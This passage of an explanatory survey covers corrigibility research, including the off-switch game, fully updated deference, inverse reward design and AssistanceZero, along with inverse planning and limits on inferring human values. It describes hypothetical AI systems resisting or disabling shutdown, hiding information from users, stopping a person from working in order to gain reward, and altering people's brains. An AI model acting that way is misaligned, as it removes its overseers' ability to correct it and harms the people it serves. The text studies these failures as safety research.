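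A hard-coded rule to shut down on command does better in Carey's example. The person orders the safe act, then shuts the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the rule fails if the robot can avoid the states in which the button works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably help either. A large reward makes correctly programmed robots shut down too. A reward that only offsets what the robot loses by shutting down leaves it indifferent, so a benefit of 0.01 is enough to make it avoid the button.

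*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* responds that every method can fail if implemented wrongly. This is true, but an off switch is supposed to work when something else has gone wrong. Carey would rather its safety depend on one small component that engineers can verify than on an entire prior and reward model.

The off-switch game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. In the example, deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. If the robot could disable the switch and judge the act from other evidence with a 2% error rate, doing so would be worth 5.8.

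MIRI's researchers call the general version of this the problem of fully updated deference. Uncertainty about the reward gives a machine a reason to consult people only while they can tell it something useful. Once it has learned all it can, that reason disappears. A machine that predicts this may also resist being shut down before then, because it expects to do more good by staying on.

Defenders of assistance games answer that a machine with the right reward would resist only when shutting it down was a mistake. The problem is then to ensure that its prior includes the true reward and that it learns correctly, as in other forms of value learning. If so, uncertainty about the reward cannot replace an off switch, because people most need the switch when the machine has learned the wrong reward. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this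 with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It might ask which colour they prefer, because it is uncertain about that, but it would not ask whether they want paperclips.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the machine five separate objectives, including deference, access to the off switch and truthfulness, instead of relying on uncertainty to produce deference. The objectives are strictly ranked so that ordinary task reward can't outweigh the safety objectives. Nayebi proves that this makes the machine corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where neither player sees everything. The designer still has to specify the objectives correctly.

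### Obedience and helpfulness

A robot that always obeys can't correct a person's mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a game in which a person gives a robot an order each round. The robot uses the orders to infer the person's reward, then decides whether to obey. They proved that the best robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the person always gives the best order. When the person is less rational, the robot can gain more in the long run by not always obeying, but it takes longer to learn what the person wants.

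These gains depend on whether the robot has the right list of features. In simulations with ten actions, robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect missing features. Suppose three actions have feature values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights makes the middle action better than both others, so a person who orders the middle action may care about something the features leave out. Their robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether it can find weights to explain each one. If it fails to find them too often, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well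 when they weren't.

The test detects only orders that the robot can't explain. It would miss the driver who turns right to visit a bakery, because a strong enough dislike of jams explains every turn. It would also miss a case Carey describes, in which the robot's model doesn't distinguish a good act from a bad one. The robot could then predict every order correctly and still carry out the bad act. Milli and colleagues conclude that, until the models are better, designers should err on the side of making robots obedient.

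### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply similar reasoning to reward functions that engineers write by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer intended. An engineer usually has particular environments in mind and chooses a reward that works well there, so they assume

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here w* is the set of weights the engineer intended and w̃ is the set the engineer wrote. The feature totals φ̃ come from the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the intended weights.

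The training map in the test environment, Lavaland, contains a target, dirt and grass. The robot encounters lava only after deployment, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training. The written reward is therefore no evidence of how bad lava is, even if it gives lava a weight of exactly 0.

Suppose reward weights of −10, 0 and 10 for a lava square are equally likely. A short cut across one lava square is worth 5 before counting the lava, and the way round is worth 3. The short cut's average value is 5, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. A robot that plans for the worst case values the short cut at −5 and goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning for this reason.

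On test maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and used 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into the familiar terrain types, since it could mistake lava for the target. One drawback of the method is that a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The authors suggest that the robot should eventually ask the designer in such cases.

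### Larger games

Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that assistance games are better than methods that learn a reward separately from acting on it, such as RLHF. As *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) summarises the argument, an assistant that learns and acts under a single policy can work out for itself when to seek information. But one of the 2020 paper's authors wrote in a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that the best policies under both approaches would tend to avoid shutdown.

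Assistance games can have counterintuitive results when the players see different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives cases where informing the person makes the robot defer less. Emmons and colleagues, in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), show that an assistant may have a reason to hide information from the person it is helping. In one example, the person has to pick one of ten versions of a software package and sees which are available, while the assistant sees which are compatible. The assistant can only hide versions from the list, so it can help by hiding the incompatible ones. This is useful if the assistant has the right reward, but a person who sees only the shortened list can't check whether it does.

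Most early experiments with assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The grid measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and both players can place and break blocks. Each correct change adds 1 to their shared reward, and each incorrect change subtracts 1.

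Standard reinforcement learning failed at this. Because the assistant didn't know the blueprint, most of its changes early in training were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next action, and a search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan.

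The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a roughly Boltzmann-rational builder. It predicted people's actions badly and completed 96% of the house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. A model trained by behavioural cloning on 18 recorded sessions with five people predicted actions much better but built too slowly. The researchers settled on a model that combined cloning with planning and built at about the right speed.

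They then compared assistants by pairing each with this simulated person on houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None |
| Trained to predict the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

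Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others. The study did not fully compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, is helpful.

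This is good evidence that large assistance games are solvable, which many researchers had doubted. It is much weaker evidence about learning values, because the conditions were as favourable as in the robotics projects. The task was fixed, a blueprint defined success exactly, and a collection of similar houses gave the assistant a suitable prior. The choice of reward mattered even under these conditions. Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself made standard reinforcement learning slightly more helpful, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself.

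They also outline how to train a chatbot in an assistance game. The messages would be the actions, and a written task description would replace θ. One language model would play a user who knows the description, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed the task. The chatbot would benefit from asking questions and would have less to gain from fooling the user, because the judge scores the result against the description. But the prior would come from the task descriptions the developers had collected, so the chatbot might never learn to ask about a wish that no description included.

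## Inverse planning in cognitive science and models of human bias

An assistant that infers rewards from behaviour needs a model of how people act, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a roughly Boltzmann-rational model predicted real builders badly. Cognitive scientists had been testing similar models since 2005 to explain how people work out each other's goals. Arora and Doshi connect this research with Russell's original interest in using IRL to model human behaviour.

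Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that people do this by inverse planning. Observers assume that others plan sensibly, then reason back from the actions to a goal that would make them sensible. Their longer paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), compares this with vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Planning likewise turns a goal into actions, and an observer recovers the goal using Bayes' rule:

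P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

This is Bayesian IRL with a short list of goals instead of every possible reward function. To calculate the first factor on the right, the researchers used an MDP in which every step has a negative reward until the agent reaches its goal. A Boltzmann choice rule allows for occasional wrong turns. Even infants aged 6 to 12 months seem to expect efficiency. After seeing a shape take an efficient route to a target, they expect it to take an efficient route again when the surroundings change.

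### The maze films

Sixteen adults watched short films of a dot moving through a maze with three targets, A, B and C. The researchers told them that each dot was an alien heading for a goal. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each film paused before the dot reached a target, and the viewers rated how likely each target was to be the goal.

Suppose the dot goes round the wall even though there is a gap. This adds two steps if it is heading for B and none if it is heading for A. With α at 0.5, a dot heading for B would go round 27% of the time and one heading for A 50% of the time, so the detour makes A about 1.9 times as likely as B. Viewers of films of this kind rated A nearly twice as likely as B. When the wall was solid, the same detour gave no evidence about the goal, and viewers rated the two about equally likely.

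Baker and colleagues compared three inverse planning models with a rule that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards. In one model the dot had a single fixed goal, in another the goal could change along the way, and in the third the dot could have a subgoal, such as an errand on the way home. In a second experiment, viewers saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment. In a third, they watched up to four paths and predicted the dot's route from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with the average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

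| Model | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier moment | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first column is weak evidence for inverse planning, since the simple rule did almost as well. The rule's errors were mostly in films where the latest steps fitted both A and B and only the earlier detour distinguished them. The third column is much stronger evidence, because predicting a new route requires some idea of what the dot is trying to do.

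No model agreed best with the viewers in every experiment. In each experiment, the model that agreed best with them also gave the dots' movements the highest probability. Baker and colleagues suggest that viewers adopt whichever kind of goal best explains all the films they have seen.

The models also fitted best with different amounts of noise. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as a mistake, so it needed the most noise. In the first experiment its best value of α was 0.5, where a lower α means more noise, compared with 2 for the model with changing goals and 2.5 for the model with subgoals. Some of what looks like human error in a simple model may therefore be behaviour with a purpose that the model leaves out.

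### False beliefs, helping and hindering

In the maze models, the agent knows where everything is. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) dropped this assumption in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. In their films, a hungry student leaves an office on a campus where three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots. The student sees the Korean truck, walks past it to look behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student wanted the Mexican truck, which isn't there, and expected to find it behind the building.

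To reproduce this inference, the researchers modelled the student with a POMDP. For each combination of tastes and initial beliefs, the program computes what the student can see from each square, updates the beliefs, and calculates how likely the student is to take the observed route. Bayes' rule then gives a joint probability for tastes and beliefs.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested a version of the model on 73 scenarios. In another experiment, viewers could not see the food carts and had to infer their positions from the path of someone searching for a favourite.

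| Model | Tastes | Beliefs | Positions of unseen carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The cue model matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model, but the researchers had fitted its weights directly to those ratings. For the carts, the cue model needed 48 new weights and still did much worse. The full model was also less precise about tastes than 0.91 suggests. It distinguished well between types of scenario, such as checking the far spot or not, but its finer predictions within each type added nothing.

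An observer with a model like this would not immediately conclude that the driver who wrongly believes the ring road is closed prefers the High Street. But a false belief and a real preference make left turns equally likely, so seeing more of them would not show which explanation is right. In the food-truck films, the walk behind the building and the turn back provide the missing evidence.

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to goals that concern another agent. They gave the helper or hinderer the reward

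R_helper = ρ E[R_other] − cost of the helper's action

where R_other is the other agent's reward. A positive ρ produces help and a negative one produces hindrance. The same formula covers pushing someone towards a goal, moving a boulder out of the way and stepping aside. An assistance game is similar, except that both players there receive exactly the same reward.

Twenty adults judged 96 clips of a large agent and a small one in a maze. An inverse planning model's predictions correlated with their judgements at 0.83 overall, compared with 0.77 for a model based on ten visual cues. The advantage came from social goals, with inverse planning scoring 0.73 at telling help from hindrance and the cue model 0.44. The cue model did slightly better when the large agent was heading for a flower or a tree.

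In one scene where people and the model disagreed, the large agent pushes the small one a single step towards a flower it had almost reached, then leaves. People saw this as help, but the model did not classify it that way because the small agent hardly needed the push, which required effort from the large agent.

### What a good fit to observers shows

These experiments measure how well a model's inferences agree with onlookers' judgments. They cannot show whether the onlookers were right about what the dots and students wanted, because the experimenters made up the paths. A model may accurately predict how people attribute goals without correctly describing how people choose. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum raise this possibility in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, comparing it with intuitive physics, where people's mental models can be simpler than the world. They think people may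 be close to optimal at finding their way around but irrational in many other situations.

*What people learn from punishment* illustrates the difference. Its inverse planning model predicts what observers conclude about an authority's motives, and about how wrong an act was, after seeing how the authority responds to it. The model predicts the different conclusions that observers with different prior beliefs draw from the same response, even though those conclusions can't all be right about the authority's motives.

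The food-truck researchers also had to set some behaviour aside. Five of their 78 original scenarios contained routes that made no sense under any combination of beliefs and tastes, because a shorter way to look behind the building was always available. These scenarios produced most of the model's largest errors in 2011, and the 2017 analysis excluded them. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but a machine that learns values from people will often have to interpret behaviour that isn't sensible.

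### The walker and the doughnut shop

Owain Evans, who co-wrote *Help or Hinder*, brought inverse planning into safety research with funding from the same institute that supported Russell's cooperative version of IRL. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) starts with the problem that people repeat the same errors. For example, someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats errors as random noise can correctly predict that this person will keep smoking and still be wrong about what they value.

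They model two causes of such errors. One is false belief, which they handle much as the food-truck studies do. The other is time inconsistency, in which people make plans that they later abandon. It can arise from **hyperbolic discounting**, which divides the value of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of discounting. With k at 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, the person switches to the $100. The γ of an ordinary MDP never causes such a reversal, because each day of delay shrinks both values by the same proportion.

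In their restaurant example, Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop, D2, on the way. Another branch of the shop, D1, was closer to where she started. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café 15, and that at the start D1 is 3 steps away, D2 is 4 and the café is 6.

| Alice's position | D1 | D2 | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6/4 = 1.5 | 6/5 = 1.2 | 15/7 ≈ 2.1 |
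| At the door of D2 | Behind her | 6 | 15/3 = 5 |

She leaves for the café because it has the highest discounted value, but at the door the doughnut is worth more to her. Evans and colleagues call such an agent Naive because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has the same tastes but is Sophisticated, so she predicts what she would do at the door. She takes an 8-step route that avoids D2. Even at that distance, the café's discounted value is 15/9, or about 1.7, which is higher than the value of a doughnut at D1.

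A plain IRL model that assumes accurate beliefs and random errors can explain Alice's walk only if she acts very randomly or likes D2 better than an identical shop. If she prefers doughnuts, she should have gone to D1, and if she prefers the café, she should have kept walking. A model that allows for Naive planning gives a definite answer from the same walk. Alice set off for the café, so it must be worth more than 10.5 to her, and she gave in at D2, so the café must be worth less than 18. She therefore prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

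The two models can also reach opposite conclusions. Suppose an observer sees the same walker eat at the doughnut shop twice and take Beth's long route to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The bias-aware model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. This probability rises if the observer initially considers very random behaviour unlikely.

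### How the restaurant model compared with people

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 subjects knew that the walker was well informed and had gone efficiently to the café twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

In another experiment, 71 subjects wrote their own explanations with no background information about the walker. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or a simple preference. For example, some thought Alice didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, or Beth had been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The model's three most plausible explanations for each walk matched theirs. Temptation scored lower in the model because it requires the café's value to fall within a narrow range.

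Fifty subjects judged the three-visit case, and 54% said the walker preferred the café. The paper gives a margin of 7 points either way, which doesn't exclude an even split, and the usual 95% margin for 50 people answering once each would be about 14. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice as the preferred one, since nearly everyone would then have said the walker preferred doughnuts.

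This evidence has the same limit as the maze studies, because the walker was a line on a map and had no preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues justify the test by assuming that people are good at reading one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations. That is plausible for choosing where to eat lunch, and they list finding a better standard as a priority. The model also treats the undiscounted values as what the walker really wants, which is a judgement about whether to count what a person prefers when planning or what they prefer at the shop door.

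### Learning biases and modelling their causes

A person's bias can help an observer infer their rewards. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, but the observer can infer that it is larger only if they know that the person is an optimist.

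Evans and colleagues chose their list of biases beforehand, but it would be convenient to learn the biases from data instead. Behaviour cannot determine both the biases and the reward without further assumptions, though a learned bias might still be more accurate than a wrong guess. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by learning the demonstrator's whole planning method. They represented it as a differentiable planner, whose parameters a program can adjust gradually to fit the data, much as it trains a neural network.

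Learning the planner sometimes recovered rewards better than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner is only approximate, and using one instead of an exact planner reduced accuracy by far more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and Gundotra's team concluded that, for the foreseeable future, such systems would need to combine flexible learning with known facts about human biases. The main obstacle was the quality of the planner, so a better one could change that conclusion.

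Another approach is to model what causes the mistakes. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that people search for a plan for a limited time, carry out part of it and then plan again. Their program keeps a set of possible goals and partial plans, and extends each plan only as new actions arrive. This lets it infer a goal from a plan that fails or has to be reversed.

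Suppose a driver goes three blocks into a dead end before turning back, and that each of those blocks adds two blocks of wasted driving. With α at 1 and two options at each block, a Boltzmann-rational driver makes each mistake 12% of the time and all three about once in 600 trips. A driver who plans only a short way ahead can make the same trip after a single oversight. An observer who assumes limited planning can therefore explain the dead end as an honest attempt to get home, while one who assumes Boltzmann rationality would see strong evidence that the driver wanted something there. Rawat and Rust describe a related model by Hoiles and colleagues, in which gathering information carries a penalty that the observer infers along with the reward.

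### Animals with the wrong model of the world

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with animals, which cannot report what they believe. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) assumes that an animal acts optimally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. Ordinary IRL estimates the agent's reward when its model of the world is known, while inverse optimal control, as the paper defines it, estimates the model when the reward is known. Inverse rational control estimates both.

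Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, applied the method to a virtual-reality task in which a "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground. The agent has to steer to where the firefly appeared, judging its own movement from the moving texture of the ground, and earns a reward if it stops close enough. An agent that stops short might be overestimating its speed, or it might not consider the extra distance worth the effort.

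The method first trains a neural network to act well across a range of beliefs and rewards. It then estimates what the agent saw and believed at each moment, and adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In tests on simulated agents, it recovered the true parameters within the error expected for the amount of data.

Testing on simulated agents is a better test of recovery than agreement with onlookers, because the researchers knew the right answer. But the simulated agents belonged to the family of models that the method searches. Daptardar and colleagues warn that a good fit to a real animal would not show that the animal belongs to that family. They also say that inferring beliefs and rewards together generally has no unique solution and becomes possible only when the model is sufficiently constrained.

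Uncertainty can make preferences easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who repeatedly make yes-or-no decisions without knowing the facts for certain. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20% must think that missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy person. Doubtful cases reveal this ratio better than clear-cut ones because they show where the doctor's threshold lies. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an observer can recover the exact trade-off even from someone who decides imperfectly. The result covers separate decisions between two options, which are much simpler than sequential planning.

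### Inverse planning and language models

In the maze and restaurant studies, the researchers specified the map and the possible goals by hand. This is manageable when the goals are three food trucks, but not for most of what people do. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces the list of goals with short Python programs, which can express subgoals, the order of steps and physical constraints. To judge a candidate program, it uses a robot planner to work out how likely the observed actions would be if a boundedly rational demonstrator had the intention the program describes.

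Other researchers have used language to help with the specification. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) builds a model of a rational agent for each new situation, and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with the inference itself. The combination is attractive because a language model can supply a wide range of goals that people might have, while inverse planning explicitly tests each one against behaviour. But a program that considers only the goals a language model suggests cannot infer one that the model leaves out, such as the driver's bakery.

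Language is also evidence about what a person believes. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, use joint inference about goals, beliefs and plans to give a meaning to statements about what someone thinks. With a model that connects such statements to behaviour, an observer who hears the driver say that the ring road is closed could learn about a belief that the driver's turns alone would not reveal.

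## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

An observer who decides that the driver turns left only because of a false belief about the ring road has inferred both a reward and a human model from the same turn. The reward is for getting home quickly, and the human model explains how wanting that leads to a left turn. The observer sees neither, and can change one and still explain the turn by changing the other. Behaviour alone cannot determine the human model, however much of it the observer records. The studies of biased walkers and limited planners avoided most of this difficulty by choosing the form of the human model beforehand.

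### Goal inference with unlimited data

In 2015 Christiano posed a version of this problem with all the practical difficulties removed. Suppose a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and thought it was still wide open. The table doesn't show which entries are mistakes, and further observation wouldn't help because the machine can already predict the person perfectly.

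A machine that only has to match an expert can copy the expert's behaviour without identifying the mistakes in it. To do better than people can, for instance at designing a city or running a company, it must keep some of their behaviour and discard the rest, and the model of their errors determines which parts it keeps. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair".

Comparing predictive accuracy, the usual way to choose between models in machine learning, can't separate preferences from mistakes, because two models can make identical predictions and disagree about which acts were errors. Christiano also doubted that there was a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising. The most likely candidate was something like reproductive success, which nobody hopes a machine will learn. Christiano accepted that people are rational enough in narrow domains, such as driving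 from one place to another, for a simple error model to work, which fits the record in robotics.

### Explanations that fit any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if

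p(R) = π

The observer knows the person's policy π completely and has to infer the planner p and the reward function R. Even this knowledge excludes no reward function, because every reward function fits when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Whatever a machine then does, its loss under at least one of these reward functions is at least half of the worst possible loss.

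Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour fits many rewards, but an observer can narrow those down by watching the agent in more environments. This doesn't work when the observer doesn't know what mistakes the agent makes, because any reward can be paired with a planner (a rule for turning rewards into behaviour) that fits what the agent does in all the environments together.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since a planner with all of someone's behaviour written into it seems contrived. Mindermann and Armstrong tested this idea on three contrived pairs. For the driver who turns left, the table shows the sensible explanation first, then these three pairs.

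| Reward | Planner | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting home soon, with a penalty for jams | Plans well but believes the ring road is closed | Tell the driver that it is open |
| 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Leave the driver alone |
| −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop the driver from turning left |
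| 0 for everything | Turns left whatever the reward | Anything, since nothing matters |

The simplicity of a planner-reward pair depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward generates the policy in one short extra step, so no pair that fits the policy can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest program. Each contrived pair consists of that program with a few lines of code around it, so it can't be much longer than the program either.

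Suppose the driver's policy takes a million bits to describe, and each extra step takes 100. Every pair that fits the policy then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the contrived pairs need at most 1,000,100. The sensible pair can therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than the contrived ones, and it could be far longer.

A similar argument applies when both the planner and the reward are negated. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the same behaviour fits someone who has the opposite values and is as bad at achieving them as the original person is good at achieving theirs. Describing −p and −R takes only a few more bits than describing p and R.

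### What the theorem proves

Mindermann and Armstrong prove these results for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which changing a sign, finding a maximum and applying a planner to a reward all take short programs. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair, and there is no agreed definition of which languages are "reasonable".

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the contrived ones. Their main argument is that a sensible pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, so choosing one view adds information that isn't in the behaviour. The conjecture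 is plausible, but there may be a short, undiscovered rule for separating wants from errors.

The result about opposite values holds even if the conjecture is false, but it is weaker than it first appears. The proof allows a small difference in complexity between the two explanations, in either direction. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times more likely than the other. A preference for simplicity might therefore favour the right values over their opposite, but this would depend on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with the person.

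Other measures of simplicity do no better. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that the contrived pairs remain simple when the measure also includes running time, provided the planner can read the reward's code. Limiting only the complexity of the reward fails because a reward of 0 for everything is as simple as possible. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but an explanation could then use one contrived pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

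Another appendix considers a machine that can change what people do, for instance by brain surgery. Suppose the machine assigns 99% probability to the view that surgery would leave the person's real values unchanged, and 1% to the view that whatever the person pursues afterwards is what they really want. Leaving the person alone is worth 10. Surgery could produce a craving that is very easy to satisfy, worth 100 if the second view is right and 9.5 otherwise. The average value of surgery is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so a small doubt about what counts as a mistake is enough to make a machine that maximises average value operate.

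### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these **normative assumptions** because they concern what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Even quite weak assumptions can narrow the possibilities a lot. For example, an observer who assumes only that hungry people usually choose food they like can rule out a planner that always picks the worst option.

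Knowledge of how minds work can narrow the choice further. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, for example, uses limits on planning to explain why a plan failed, rather than assuming the agent wanted to fail. The appendices also describe a poker game in which Alice holds an excellent hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. Her call looks the same either way, but someone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the observer knows what each part of the procedure refers to, since the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

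Asking Alice what she wants would be easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and Christiano's table already contains her answer to every possible question. To learn from her answers, an observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. That is often reasonable, although Mindermann and Armstrong cite studies in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument, and described their values differently when the questions came in a different order.

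### When more data makes the inference worse

An observer who accepts the need for assumptions can still choose inaccurate ones. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe another Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work has a reward of −1, finishing has an unknown reward R, and each day of delay reduces R very slightly. A perfectly rational person would start at once or not at all. Alice cares about the paper but puts it off until the last day.

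They simulated an observer who assumes that Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise. With each idle day, this observer wrongly becomes surer that the paper isn't worth the effort to her, and after six days it is very confident. As a rough illustration, suppose the observer expects Alice to wait on half of the days if she cares about the paper and on 90% of them if she doesn't. Each idle day then multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by 1.8, and six idle days multiply them by about 34.

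When Alice finally does the work, the observer's estimate of R only returns to roughly where it started, because its best explanation for all nine days is that she acts very randomly. A second simulated observer, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

Choosing the model that predicts best may not prevent such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring jobs is right on 99 days, so it beats a model with the true goal if a small flaw makes that model wrong on two. The first model would still predict that the person will carry on with the job even when a shortcut to the goal appears. Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that a model with the true goal might also predict finer details of how the person works, but they point out that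 language models that did not use the tree structure of sentences had predicted text better than those built around it.

Their example of a smoker called Bob is a harder case than someone who smokes while wishing to quit. Bob would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse. Considering more hypothetical situations therefore wouldn't refute the theory that he values smoking. Most people would still hesitate to conclude that a machine should offer him cigarettes.

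### How accurate the human model has to be

No model of human behavior will be perfect, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically and 1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

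Some errors are harmless on this scale. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proves that with unlimited data, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong α still gets the ranking right, because the mistake only rescales the rewards. (In the earlier driver example, a wrong α changed the jam penalty only because the observer had fixed the value of getting home at 10, which ruled out rescaling.) The same observer also correctly identifies the best policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often, however they choose among the others.

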